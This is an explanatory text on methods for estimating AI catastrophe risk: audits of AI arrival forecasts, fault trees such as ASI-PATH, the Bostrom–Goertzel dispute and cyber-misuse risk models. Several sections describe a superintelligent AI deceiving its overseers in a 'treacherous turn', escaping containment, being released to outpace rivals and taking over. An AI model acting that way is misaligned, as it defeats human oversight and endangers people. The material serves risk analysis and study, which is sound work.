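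The main example came from particle colliders. Some people feared that the RHIC, a collider in New York State, might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists argued in around 30 steps that the chance was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of containing one, which is more than a million times the risk it was meant to establish. The argument did contain a flaw, because it relied on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that people could only ever observe a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. After correcting for this, they arrived at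 an even lower limit of less than one in a trillion per year, so the physicists' conclusion held despite the flaw in their argument.

Several independent arguments for the same conclusion are less likely to all be wrong than any one of them. If three arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a thousand. The physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole used this approach. They argued that such black holes would evaporate. Any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, in which case cosmic-ray evidence would rule out the danger. Uncharged ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Their paper gave no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists,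 Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned a probability of less than 10^-40 in a talk at the Future of Humanity Institute. A probability that small adds almost nothing to the total risk once a reader allows for any realistic chance that the arguments are wrong.

Ord and his co-authors thought the collider's safety report needed more work. If 1,000 expected deaths were the most society would accept, and the report had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if it were flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

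Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but the paper argues that this reasoning doesn't forbid it, because not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world and the two risks cancel. The paper also applies the method to itself. If there is a 90% chance that the correction is mistaken and the reported one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million still gives a risk of about one in ten million. The related worry about letting tiny probabilities dominate every decision hardly applies to AI, because, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes, the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

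### The 2012 audit

Although nobody can count how often arguments about AI catastrophe have failed, some predictions of when human-level AI would arrive could be checked, because people had been making them since the 1950s and some of the dates had passed. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute and found 257 predictions about AI, including 95 of when it would arrive. The others included descriptions of what would follow if AI existed, plans for building it and arguments that it was impossible.

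Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the collection. They sorted the methods of prediction into six classes:

- causal models, which explain why something will happen
- non-causal models, which extend a trend such as Moore's law without explaining it
- the outside view
- philosophical arguments
- expert authority
- non-expert authority

Many predictors combined several of these. Kurzweil, for example, grouped biological evolution with computing, built a model on the combination, and relied on his standing as an inventor to make it credible.

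To compare the 95 timelines, Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. If someone had given a date only for partial AI or for superintelligence, he used that date unchanged. Reducing a prediction to one year loses a good deal of information. For example, "within 100 years" becomes a date 50 years away and "in about 100 years" becomes a date 100 years away, though both predictors may mean much the same.

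The predicted dates often differed by fifty years, and seven predictors chose years after 2100. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, calculated a standard deviation of 26 years without those seven. This spread limits how accurate the predictions can be, because the typical (root-mean-square) error of a set of dates is at least as large as their standard deviation, whatever the true date is.

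The 2012 paper also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. The paper compared the dates in 55 predictions with the year in which each predictor could expect to die. Only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of that year, which did not support the joke. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to matter but too far off for the prediction to embarrass anyone. This joke fit the data better. The paper attributed 62 predictions to experts and 33 to non-experts, and 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the non-expert ones put AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

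The similarity between those two groups became the paper's best-known result. The paper found the same pattern among 15 predictions that had already failed, and concluded that expertise did not improve predictions of when AI would arrive.

### The wrong column

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake, and is an example of argument error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for predictions made by "expert authority", one of the six methods. That label was on 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date had therefore counted as a non-expert, while an outsider who deferred to experts could count as an expert. Good, Moravec, Kurzweil and two others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and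 Sotala agreed that this had happened, but they had already repeated the claim in the 2014 paper.

Armstrong supplied new figures after someone had classified the predictors by what they actually did.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

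The groups now look quite different, but the dataset has only 13 predictions from AGI researchers, so each one moves that group's percentages by about eight points. These figures remove the evidence that AI researchers and everyone else were guessing in the same way, but they don't show that any group is more accurate.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a wider clean-up, which cut the collection from 95 predictions to 65. The team removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, entries that weren't about general AI, and survey averages that Wang and Potter had entered as single predictions. It also added some missing predictions. The median date stayed at 2030 by Armstrong's measure. AI Impacts preferred to record the year from which each predictor had implied that AI was more likely than not, which gave a median of 2037. Among predictions made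 since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. Age had almost no correlation with the predicted wait for AI (−0.017), which is further evidence against the joke about dying predictors.

AI Impacts did not repeat the original tests on the new data, but it examined some of the same questions. The supposed resemblance between failed predictions and newer ones is weaker than it sounds, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date had passed. The 15 failures therefore exclude every early forecaster who chose a distant year. AI Impacts points out in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that comparing failures with all predictions is not the same as comparing old predictions with new ones. Predictions made before and after 2000 did put AI about equally far ahead. The six made before 1980 were all more optimistic than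 the overall median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. But Michie's survey from the early 1970s, with 63 respondents by AI Impacts' count, found researchers no more optimistic than those in modern surveys. The belief that early AI researchers were wildly overconfident may come in large part from the few who made public statements.

Public predictions of when AI will arrive probably lean early, because people who expect it soon have more reason to announce their dates. Similar people tend to give dates about a decade later when surveyed. AI Impacts sees only weak evidence that people always predict AI twenty or thirty years ahead. Such a habit wouldn't necessarily show bias, because someone who knows very little about when AI will come, and learns very little each year, could reasonably keep predicting that it is the same number of years away.

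### When experts deserve trust

Armstrong and Sotala had a second reason to doubt the predictions, and the spreadsheet error doesn't affect it. It came from psychologists' research on which kinds of task allow people to become good judges. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein tried to reconcile two bodies of research that seemed to conflict. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would go and act on it, with good results. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he remained confident in them.

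The two men agreed that good intuition requires an environment with regular patterns and enough opportunity to learn them. For example, fires spread in regular ways, and a fire commander soon sees whether a plan worked. A person's confidence does not indicate whether these conditions hold.

Shanteau (1992) proposed in *Competence in experts* that competence depends partly on the task, and Armstrong and Sotala reproduced his list of ten task features that help or hinder experts. Here are five of them, applied to forecasts of AI's arrival and the harm it might do.

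| What helps experts | Date of human-level AI | Probability of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Only on steps along the way, such as computing speed | Very little |
| Repetition | A single event | A single event at most |
| Agreement among experts | Gaps of fifty years | From about 0% to 99% |
| Objective analysis | Possible for trends, not for what AI requires | Possible for parts of the argument |
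| Problem that divides into parts | To some extent | To some extent |

In Armstrong and Sotala's view, the only feature that clearly favours AI forecasters is that people expect them to make errors. Forecasters can improve their position on the other features by breaking the question into smaller ones and practising on those with early answers. Grace's 2016 survey asked researchers about nearer milestones as well as human-level AI. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later found that the researchers had dated six of the nearer milestones too early and six too late, as unbiased forecasters would.

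Experts can also turn their judgement into a formula. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality tests, and a researcher fitted a simple equation to each clinician's decisions. On new cases, the equation was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated, because it treated similar cases more consistently. An equation fitted to someone's opinions about AI can also make those opinions consistent, but unlike the study, which had 861 patients, AI forecasters have no set of past cases to check whether the equation is more accurate than the person.

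Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress that comes from applying known methods with enough money and labour, and people can forecast it fairly well, as with Moore's law. Insight is much harder to forecast, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem. Bostrom's 1998 calculation and others like it treat AI as a matter of grind once the hardware exists, which is the point in dispute.

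Armstrong and colleagues looked at famous predictions to see whether a reader at the time could have picked the good ones. In 1955 four leading computer scientists and mathematicians proposed that ten people could make a significant advance on language, abstraction and self-improving machines in one summer. They knew more about computers than almost anyone and divided the problem sensibly, yet they were badly wrong. Ten years later Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in the field, predicted that AI's early successes would give way to disappointment. He was largely right, and he gave good reasons, such as the ambiguity of ordinary language. But he also suggested that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do, which was a worse mistake than any he had criticised. A sensible reader in 1965 would have trusted the experts, and could not have learned from track records or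 credentials that this was a mistake.

Kurzweil's predictions were a better test because many of them had dates. The team split his 1999 forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of the volunteers' 531 assessments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". The team considered 42% impressive because many of the statements were specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil had counted 102 out of 108 predictions as correct in one case and 127 out of 147 in another. He rated himself at about 90%, far above the independent judges' figure, so he wasn't learning much from his errors. The team advised trusting his model of steadily improving computers more than his personal judgement.

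### Testing a trend by changing history

A model that only extends a trend has no stated causes to criticise. In *Non-causal models*, an online post from 2012, Armstrong proposed checking such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, a test he called counterfactual resiliency. You can imagine changes to the past events the model uses that would alter its prediction but plausibly not the real outcome. You can also imagine a different outcome while keeping those events the same. If either is easy to do, the model probably omits something important.

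Armstrong applied the test to Hanson's model, which used the timing of farming and industry to predict another burst of growth. A different climate could have delayed farming by thousands of years, and ancient Greece might have begun a slow industrial revolution. Either change would give the model a different date for AI, though it isn't clear why the number of plants that early people could farm should affect how hard AI is to build. The model also fails the second form of the test. If human brains had been easier to preserve and slice, scientists might have copied them in software decades ago, even if the history of farming and industry had stayed the same. Kurzweil's version, which includes the whole of evolution, fails in the same way because an asteroid could have changed its dates. Moore's law does much better on the test. Removing one company or one type of chip from history doesn't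 seem to stop it, provided that markets and industrial civilisation continue.

The test also exposes a problem with the rule of succession, which Davidson later used as his starting point. Suppose a few philosophers had founded a field called AI in 1936 and achieved nothing for twenty years. This would hardly change when AGI arrives, but by 2020 there would be 84 years of failure instead of 64, and the rule would give a 16% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 20%.

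One reader of the post objected that Moore's law looks robust only because it has about 25 data points, while Hanson had four. Another pointed out that people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years without it. That suggests its timing was less accidental than Armstrong supposed, although the end of the last ice age might explain the clustering. The test can't refute a model by itself, because it compares the model with someone's opinion of what could have happened. But it works well for finding the assumption people disagree about. Here, Hanson's defenders have to say that the pace of history was close to inevitable, and they can then look for evidence for that.

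### From dates to risks

The audit can't provide the chance of error that Ord's formula requires. All 15 predictions that had come due by 2012 were wrong because nobody had built human-level AI, and the failure rate would stay at 100% until someone did. Most predictors had also given a date without a probability, and Armstrong's reduction removed any ranges, so the data can't be used to measure calibration.

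No one in the audit estimated the chance of catastrophe. The audit bears on risk estimates indirectly, because a forecast of catastrophe by 2050 includes a forecast of when AI will arrive, and any error in that date affects the whole forecast. The conditions for expertise are worse for risk than for dates, so there is even less reason to defer to an expert's unexplained probability. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that forecasters should be far less certain about dates. That means giving more weight to early dates as well as late ones, so the audit doesn't imply that the risk is low.

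Many of the dates that were still in the future in 2012 are still in the future in late 2026. Armstrong's median of 2030 is four years away, and Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The typical date looks more reasonable now than it did to the auditors. It is close to Kokotajlo's current forecasts for automated coding and about a decade before the median in the latest survey of AI researchers. If human-level AI arrives around 2030, everyone who said "twenty years" in 2010 will have been right. That would be poor evidence of skill, because someone who always says "twenty years" will eventually be right, and people who said it in 1960 and 1985 were wrong.

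Forecasts have since become easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* is part of a yearly series that collects new predictions and evaluates those from earlier years. The AI Futures Project publishes probability distributions, and its members write in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* that they "certainly cannot confidently predict a specific year". A distribution shows how likely its author considered each possible date, so later readers can score it without choosing a midpoint for the author.

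## Fault trees of superintelligence catastrophe and their successors, 2013–2026

Armstrong and Sotala had advised forecasters to break the question of AI's arrival into smaller ones. Nuclear engineers had long done something similar with fault trees. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), fault trees were first used on a large scale in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a reactor disaster into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined them. In 2013 Tony Barrett and Seth Baum of GCRI, with a colleague, published a fault-tree study of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Barrett and Baum then applied the technique to superintelligence.

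An analyst builds a fault tree by putting the disaster at the top, the events that could cause it below, and the causes of those events below them, continuing down until the events are simple enough to estimate.

### AND gates and OR gates

Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, one of them is enough. If the lower events are independent, the rules are

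AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR rule subtracts the chance that none of the events happens from 1. Suppose two independent safeguards contain an AI, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the AI can escape only when both fail, the chance of escape is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If it can escape when either fails, the chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

Two failures are independent if learning about one does not change the probability of the other. Independence is doubtful here, because an AI clever enough to defeat one safeguard can probably defeat the other. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI is very capable. Each safeguard fails 55% of the time if it is, and 5% of the time if it is not. Each safeguard still has a 10% chance of failing overall, but the combined probabilities change.

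| Relation between the two failures | Both fail (AND) | At least one fails (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 0% | 20% |
| Independent | 1% | 19% |
| The AI's ability affects both | 3.25% | 16.75% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |

An analyst who overlooks such a common cause will therefore underestimate the probability at an AND gate and overestimate it at an OR gate. For an AND gate, the analyst can correct this by estimating the probability of each event given that the earlier ones have happened. In the third row, the second safeguard fails 32.5% of the time when the first has failed, so the correct probability that both fail is 10% × 32.5% = 3.25%.

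### ASI-PATH

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree called ASI-PATH for one kind of disaster. In this scenario, people build a "seed" AI that can improve itself. It becomes more intelligent, a process known as takeoff, until it is an artificial superintelligence (ASI). It then gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, enough superiority to dominate the world completely, and causes a global catastrophe.

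Six conditions must all hold for the catastrophe to happen. The first three give the AI its advantage, and the other three lead it to use that advantage destructively.

| | Condition | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | People may be unable to build human-level AI, or such an AI may be unable to build a better one |
| P2 | Somebody creates a seed AI | Nobody succeeds, or review boards stop the dangerous projects |
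| P3 | Containment fails | Limits on takeoff, restrictions built into the AI, or other AIs that keep it in check |
| P4 | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Designers or trainers give it safe goals |
| P5 | The AI does not make its own goals safe | Sufficiently intelligent minds may become cooperative by themselves |
| P6 | Nobody deters it | Another agent convinces it that an attack is against its interests |

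Bostrom has argued that nobody could deter a superintelligence that had a decisive advantage, which would make P6 equal to 1. On P5, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro has argued that even an AI with the goal of playing chess well could be dangerous, because it might seize the world's resources to play better.

The top event is a major global catastrophe, which is not quite the same as an existential catastrophe. Barrett and Baum left open what counts as a major global catastrophe, but they assumed, for the purposes of the paper, that an AI's dominance over humanity is not a catastrophe by itself. Someone who considers a permanent loss of control an existential catastrophe would need a different tree, because the three conditions on the left would be enough to cause one.

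Lower layers give the causes of some of these conditions. A seed AI could be a new design, a copy of a human brain or something else, so these alternatives feed an OR gate. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model, so these steps feed an AND gate. If each step had a 50% chance of success given that the earlier ones succeeded, the chance of copying a brain would be 12.5%.

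The choice of gate can greatly change the estimated chance that containment fails. Containment has two parts, limiting takeoff and holding a superintelligence if takeoff happens anyway. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if one part "or" the other fails, but in their next sentence they say the AI must take off "and" escape. "And" fits their definition better, since an AI that never takes off doesn't need holding. If each part had an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 75% with "or" and 25% with "and".

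Some of the conditions also affect one another. An early seed AI would run on slower hardware, so its takeoff would probably be slower and easier to contain, but researchers would have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals. The date when somebody builds the seed AI therefore moves P3 and P4 in opposite directions, and an analyst would need separate estimates for early and late dates.

The part of the tree about safe goals is the most tentative. Barrett and Baum found two main schools of thought, one favoring mathematical proofs of safety before anyone starts the AI and the other favoring training it towards good goals while it improves, and they added a third branch for anything else. Each approach could fail because nobody tries it, its theory is wrong, programmers implement it badly, an adversary interferes, or for some other reason. Each failure could come before or during takeoff,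 which gives 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom of the tree.

A second version lists four measures that designers could build in before takeoff: safe goals, goals that stay the same as the AI changes itself, openness to correction, and other measures. Barrett and Baum didn't know whether any one of these would be enough or whether designers would need all four, so they labelled the gate "AND/OR?". If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 6% with an AND gate, where all four must fail, and 94% with an OR gate, where one failure is enough. Better estimates of the four probabilities would not show which gate is right. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate, and equal weights in this example would give a 50% chance of failure.

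They put no numbers in the tree. Many of the probabilities were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. They still thought somebody should estimate them carefully, and that the empty tree was useful in the meantime because it showed where the uncertainty lay and where people could intervene. The tree also helps compare interventions, whatever the total risk is. That risk is the product of the six conditions' probabilities, so an action that lowers one of them reduces the risk by the same proportion. Cutting a probability from 20% to 10% halves the risk, while cutting one from 90% to 80% lowers it by only a ninth.

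Koessler and Schuett think variations on fault trees could be very useful, but they doubt that fault trees alone can give much insight into AI catastrophes, which involve interacting technical, economic and political events as well as failed components. ASI-PATH is open to this criticism. For example, a race between companies could raise P2, P3 and P4 together, but the top layers don't include it as a separate event.

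### Putting numbers on a disagreement

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) published the first numbers in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used the tree to compare the views of Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who had criticised Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They picked three disagreements, each corresponding to one of the six conditions.

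The first is about whether people would notice in time that an AI has bad values. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak, because it understands that people would otherwise reprogram it, and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel replies that keeping up an elaborate deception is difficult, and that an AI of middling intelligence would probably misbehave before it had learned both what people object to and how to hide it. Baum and his co-authors call this the "sordid stumble". If Goertzel is right, people can contain the AI earlier, so P3 is lower.

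Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values, which determines P4. Bostrom points out that it is easier to build an AI whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi than one with anything like human values. Goertzel draws on an argument by Kaj Sotala that human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but that AI is getting better at learning complicated things.

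The last disagreement concerns P5. Bostrom expects an AI to protect its goals from change, because its present goals are more likely to be achieved if its future self still has them. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might end up with the same values, centred on things such as joy, growth and choice. He admits these values could be abstract enough to include value systems people would find abhorrent.

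For each condition, the authors estimated one probability that follows from Bostrom's position and one that follows from Goertzel's. They then weighted the two by how convincing they themselves found each argument:

P = P1 × P2 × P6 × (average P3) × (average P4) × (average P5)

where each average is (weight on Bostrom × Bostrom's value) + (weight on Goertzel × Goertzel's value), and the weights add up to 1. They set P1, P2 and P6 to 1, because those conditions played no part in the disagreement.

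| Condition | Value from Bostrom's position | Value from Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4: people fail to make goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5: AI does not make its goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

The product is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 25%. Bostrom's values alone give 51%, Goertzel's alone give 10%, and equal weights give 26%. Neither man supplied these probabilities. Three other people inferred the 51% from parts of Bostrom's book after assuming that somebody will certainly build a seed AI, so it is not his own p(doom).

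The 25% estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The authors thought P2 was much less than 1, and with a P2 of 20% the estimate would fall to 5%. They also warned that both experts could be wrong, and that allowing for other views could move the answer almost anywhere between 0 and 1. They added that they had made the estimates with little effort, mainly as an illustration, and that some could be off by several orders of magnitude. The exercise is better evidence about how the method works than about the size of the risk.

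The model can be used to find which disagreement most affects the total. Swapping the weights on the treacherous turn, so that Bostrom gets 0.9, raises the result only from 25% to 29%, because the authors thought that spotting bad values was one part of containment and set the two probabilities close together. Swapping the weights on the difficulty of teaching values raises the result to 35%, and swapping them on whether an AI's values converge lowers it to 15%. By these numbers, the famous argument about deceptive AI is the least important of the three. But the authors put little weight on deception partly because the AI of 2017 could recognise faces and was nowhere near able to outwit people, so a forecaster using the model today would have to reassess that weight.

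The formula also treats the three disagreements as separate questions, so someone can side with Bostrom on one and Goertzel on another. Someone who thinks one of the two is right about everything, but can't tell which, should average their final results instead. That gives (51% + 10%) ÷ 2, or about 31%, compared with 26% from equal weights on each question. The difference comes from covariance between the answers, as it did when survey researchers multiplied averages.

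A harder problem is that the tree omits a path to catastrophe. If AIs converge on universal values, an AI that people successfully gave good values might drift away from them. The paper mentions this possibility, but its tree allows catastrophe only if people fail to make the AI's goals safe. With Goertzel's probabilities, containment fails half the time and people succeed with the goals 60% of the time. If 10% of those well-designed AIs later drifted into dangerous goals, the missing path would add 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3 percentage points, to his 10% chance of catastrophe.

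### Many routes to disaster

ASI-PATH multiplies the probabilities of the conditions in a single scenario, so each added condition can only lower the total. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018), Sotala summarised a book chapter in which he looked for other scenarios. He wrote that most discussion of AI risk assumes that a research group builds an AI which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics can fairly object that this scenario contains many specific details. Sotala answered that disaster could come by any of several routes.

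An AI might not need to be superintelligent to cause a catastrophe. Great skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people might be enough, even if the AI was poor at other things. It might not need to escape either, because a company could set it free to keep up with competitors, or criminals could release it. An AI that officially only gave advice could end up running a company if its advice had always been right and no manager dared to ignore it. If several AIs existed, one might attack early, despite poor odds, because it expected a stronger rival to act first.

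Sotala gave no probabilities, but the OR rule shows why his point matters. If five independent routes each have a 3% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.97⁵ = 14.1%

Judging the total by any single route would underestimate it almost fivefold.

The same arithmetic can exaggerate a risk. Fifteen routes at 3% each would give 37%, and a writer can always list more. Dividing one route into three more detailed versions doesn't create new risk, so the three must share the original 3%. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. Suppose all five require AI with bad goals, which has a 20% chance of occurring, and each route has a 15% chance if it does. Each route still has a 3% chance overall, but the total falls from 14.1% to 11.1%.

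An OR gate also requires every route to end in the same disaster. Sotala deliberately included catastrophes that kill ten million people or more but leave humanity in control. He thought these could cause enough turmoil to make a later, existential disaster more likely. Before counting them toward a probability of extinction, a forecaster has to estimate how likely they are to lead to it.

Real cases usually combine AND and OR gates. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a disaster that happens if two conditions hold together or if a third holds. If the three conditions are independent and have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 5%, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. An argument such as Joseph Carlsmith's, which multiplies the probabilities of six premises, covers only the part under the AND gate.

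### Models of particular harms

Fault trees of superintelligence catastrophe still lacked detail and data. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, found a notable lack of step-by-step accounts of how present AI systems could come to threaten humanity. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that the people who write scenarios and the people who estimate probabilities often work separately. Risk analysts who wanted to combine scenarios with probability estimates mostly studied narrower harms, such as cyberattacks, for which at least some records exist.

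In 2025 Anna Katariina Wisakanto and three co-authors adapted the nuclear industry's methods into a general procedure for AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors work through a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from these features to possible harms, and backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. This is meant to turn up dangers that nobody would have thought of by starting from a familiar story. To estimate likelihood, the procedure multiplies three factors:

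P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

Multiplying chances of 50%, 10% and 2%, for example, gives 0.1%. The assessors place results in bands that span orders of magnitude instead of reporting exact figures. This seems wise, because if each of the three chances could be three times too high or too low, the product could be 27 times too high or too low. The formula fits misuse better than misalignment, where the danger doesn't depend on anyone misusing the AI.

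SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risk, developed a more detailed method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate the yearly damage from one type of attack as

damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

They estimate each quantity first without AI and then with it, and the difference between the two totals is the harm that AI adds. Because the quantities are multiplied together, modest increases in each can greatly increase the total. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 120 groups, 8 attempts, 3% and $1.2 million, the expected damage rises to about $35 million.

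Murray and colleagues calculate the probability of success from a tree of the steps in the attack. An attacker might get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and must then install malicious code. Besides AND and OR gates, they use a "choice" gate for mutually exclusive options, such as smuggling data out through the internet or on a memory stick, where trying both would increase the risk of discovery. They leave out the small extra probability that analysts often add for routes missing from the tree.

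### From a benchmark score to a probability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for AI systems. SaferAI uses one called Cybench, a collection of exercises from hacking competitions. The method relies on experts to relate an AI's score to the probability of real-world events, because the score is not itself such a probability.

The analysts first rank the tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they can do this using the time it took the first people to solve each task. They then pick about five tasks spread across the range. For each one, they ask experts to imagine an AI that solves that task and all easier ones more than 90% of the time but usually fails at harder ones. The experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that AI would be to succeed at a particular step, such as developing a certain piece of malware.

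In an invented example, the experts put the group's chance at 20% without AI, 35% with an AI that can solve tasks up to the third, and 50% with one that can solve tasks up to the fourth. Interpolation gives 42.5% for an AI whose ability falls halfway between those two tasks. If the group must also break in first (a 30% chance) and then avoid detection (a 50% chance), that AI raises its overall chance of success from 3% to 6.4%. With 100 groups making 5 attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 15 to 32. If AI also lets each group make 8 attempts, the number rises to 51.

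Experts give each answer as a best guess with a lowest and highest plausible value and say how confident they are in that range. They answer alone, discuss their reasons together and then answer again. For quantities without a natural upper limit, the analysts fit a distribution whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an attacker's estimated number of attempts is at least 1, most likely 5 and at most 21, the mean is 7, because the high maximum pulls it above the most likely value. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the quantities, taking all the values in each draw from the same expert. This avoids the mistake of multiplying medians from different experts.

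*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one type, and language models simulating experts gave estimates on a larger scale. The best AI available at the time raised the estimated risk for seven of the nine attack types, and an AI able to do every task in the benchmarks raised it significantly further. Neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI, and no single factor explained most of the increase in risk.

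The authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 1. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the most capable AI. The language models gave probabilities close to the experts' but often gave much smaller increases in the quantities, so their totals were lower. Nobody knows whether the experts' or the models' estimates are more accurate.

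SaferAI tested whether its human reviewers were paying attention by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities in a model, along with the reasons given for them, before sending it to an expert. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that reviewers would catch obvious mistakes, but the test involved only one person, and an expert can recognise a wrong number without being able to supply an accurate one.

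### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Governments and companies may also want to know whether a risk has crossed a threshold at which they have promised to act. In aviation, the American regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. California's law on advanced AI models defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but a developer still needs a way to estimate the probability of such an event.

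In early 2026, Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and several colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks for this in a paper on thresholds for AI-enabled cyber threats. Their network differs from a list of the steps in one attack because it includes the defenders and because an analyst can update it with new evidence.

In a small example network with invented numbers, an AI has a 30% chance of being highly capable at hacking, and defences have a 40% chance of being weak. The yearly chance of an attack that costs over $1 billion depends on both the AI's hacking ability and the strength of the defences.

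| | Weak defences | Strong defences |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI | 20% | 5% |
| Less capable AI | 2% | 1% |

Weighting the risk in each of the four cells by that cell's probability gives an overall risk of 4.3%, just below a 5% threshold. The AI then passes a hacking test that 80% of highly capable AIs and 20% of other AIs pass. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is highly capable rises from 30% to 63%, and the risk rises to 7.5%. The developer would now have to act, because the risk is above the threshold. If better security cut the chance of weak defences from 40% to 10%, the risk would fall to 4.5%.

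Networks like this quickly become unwieldy. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of their 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and there is too little data to estimate them. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other.

### The 2026 workshop

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the results of a workshop at which 22 experts discussed SaferAI's method and Bayesian networks, and what both still lack. They focused on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on some forms of losing control of AI.

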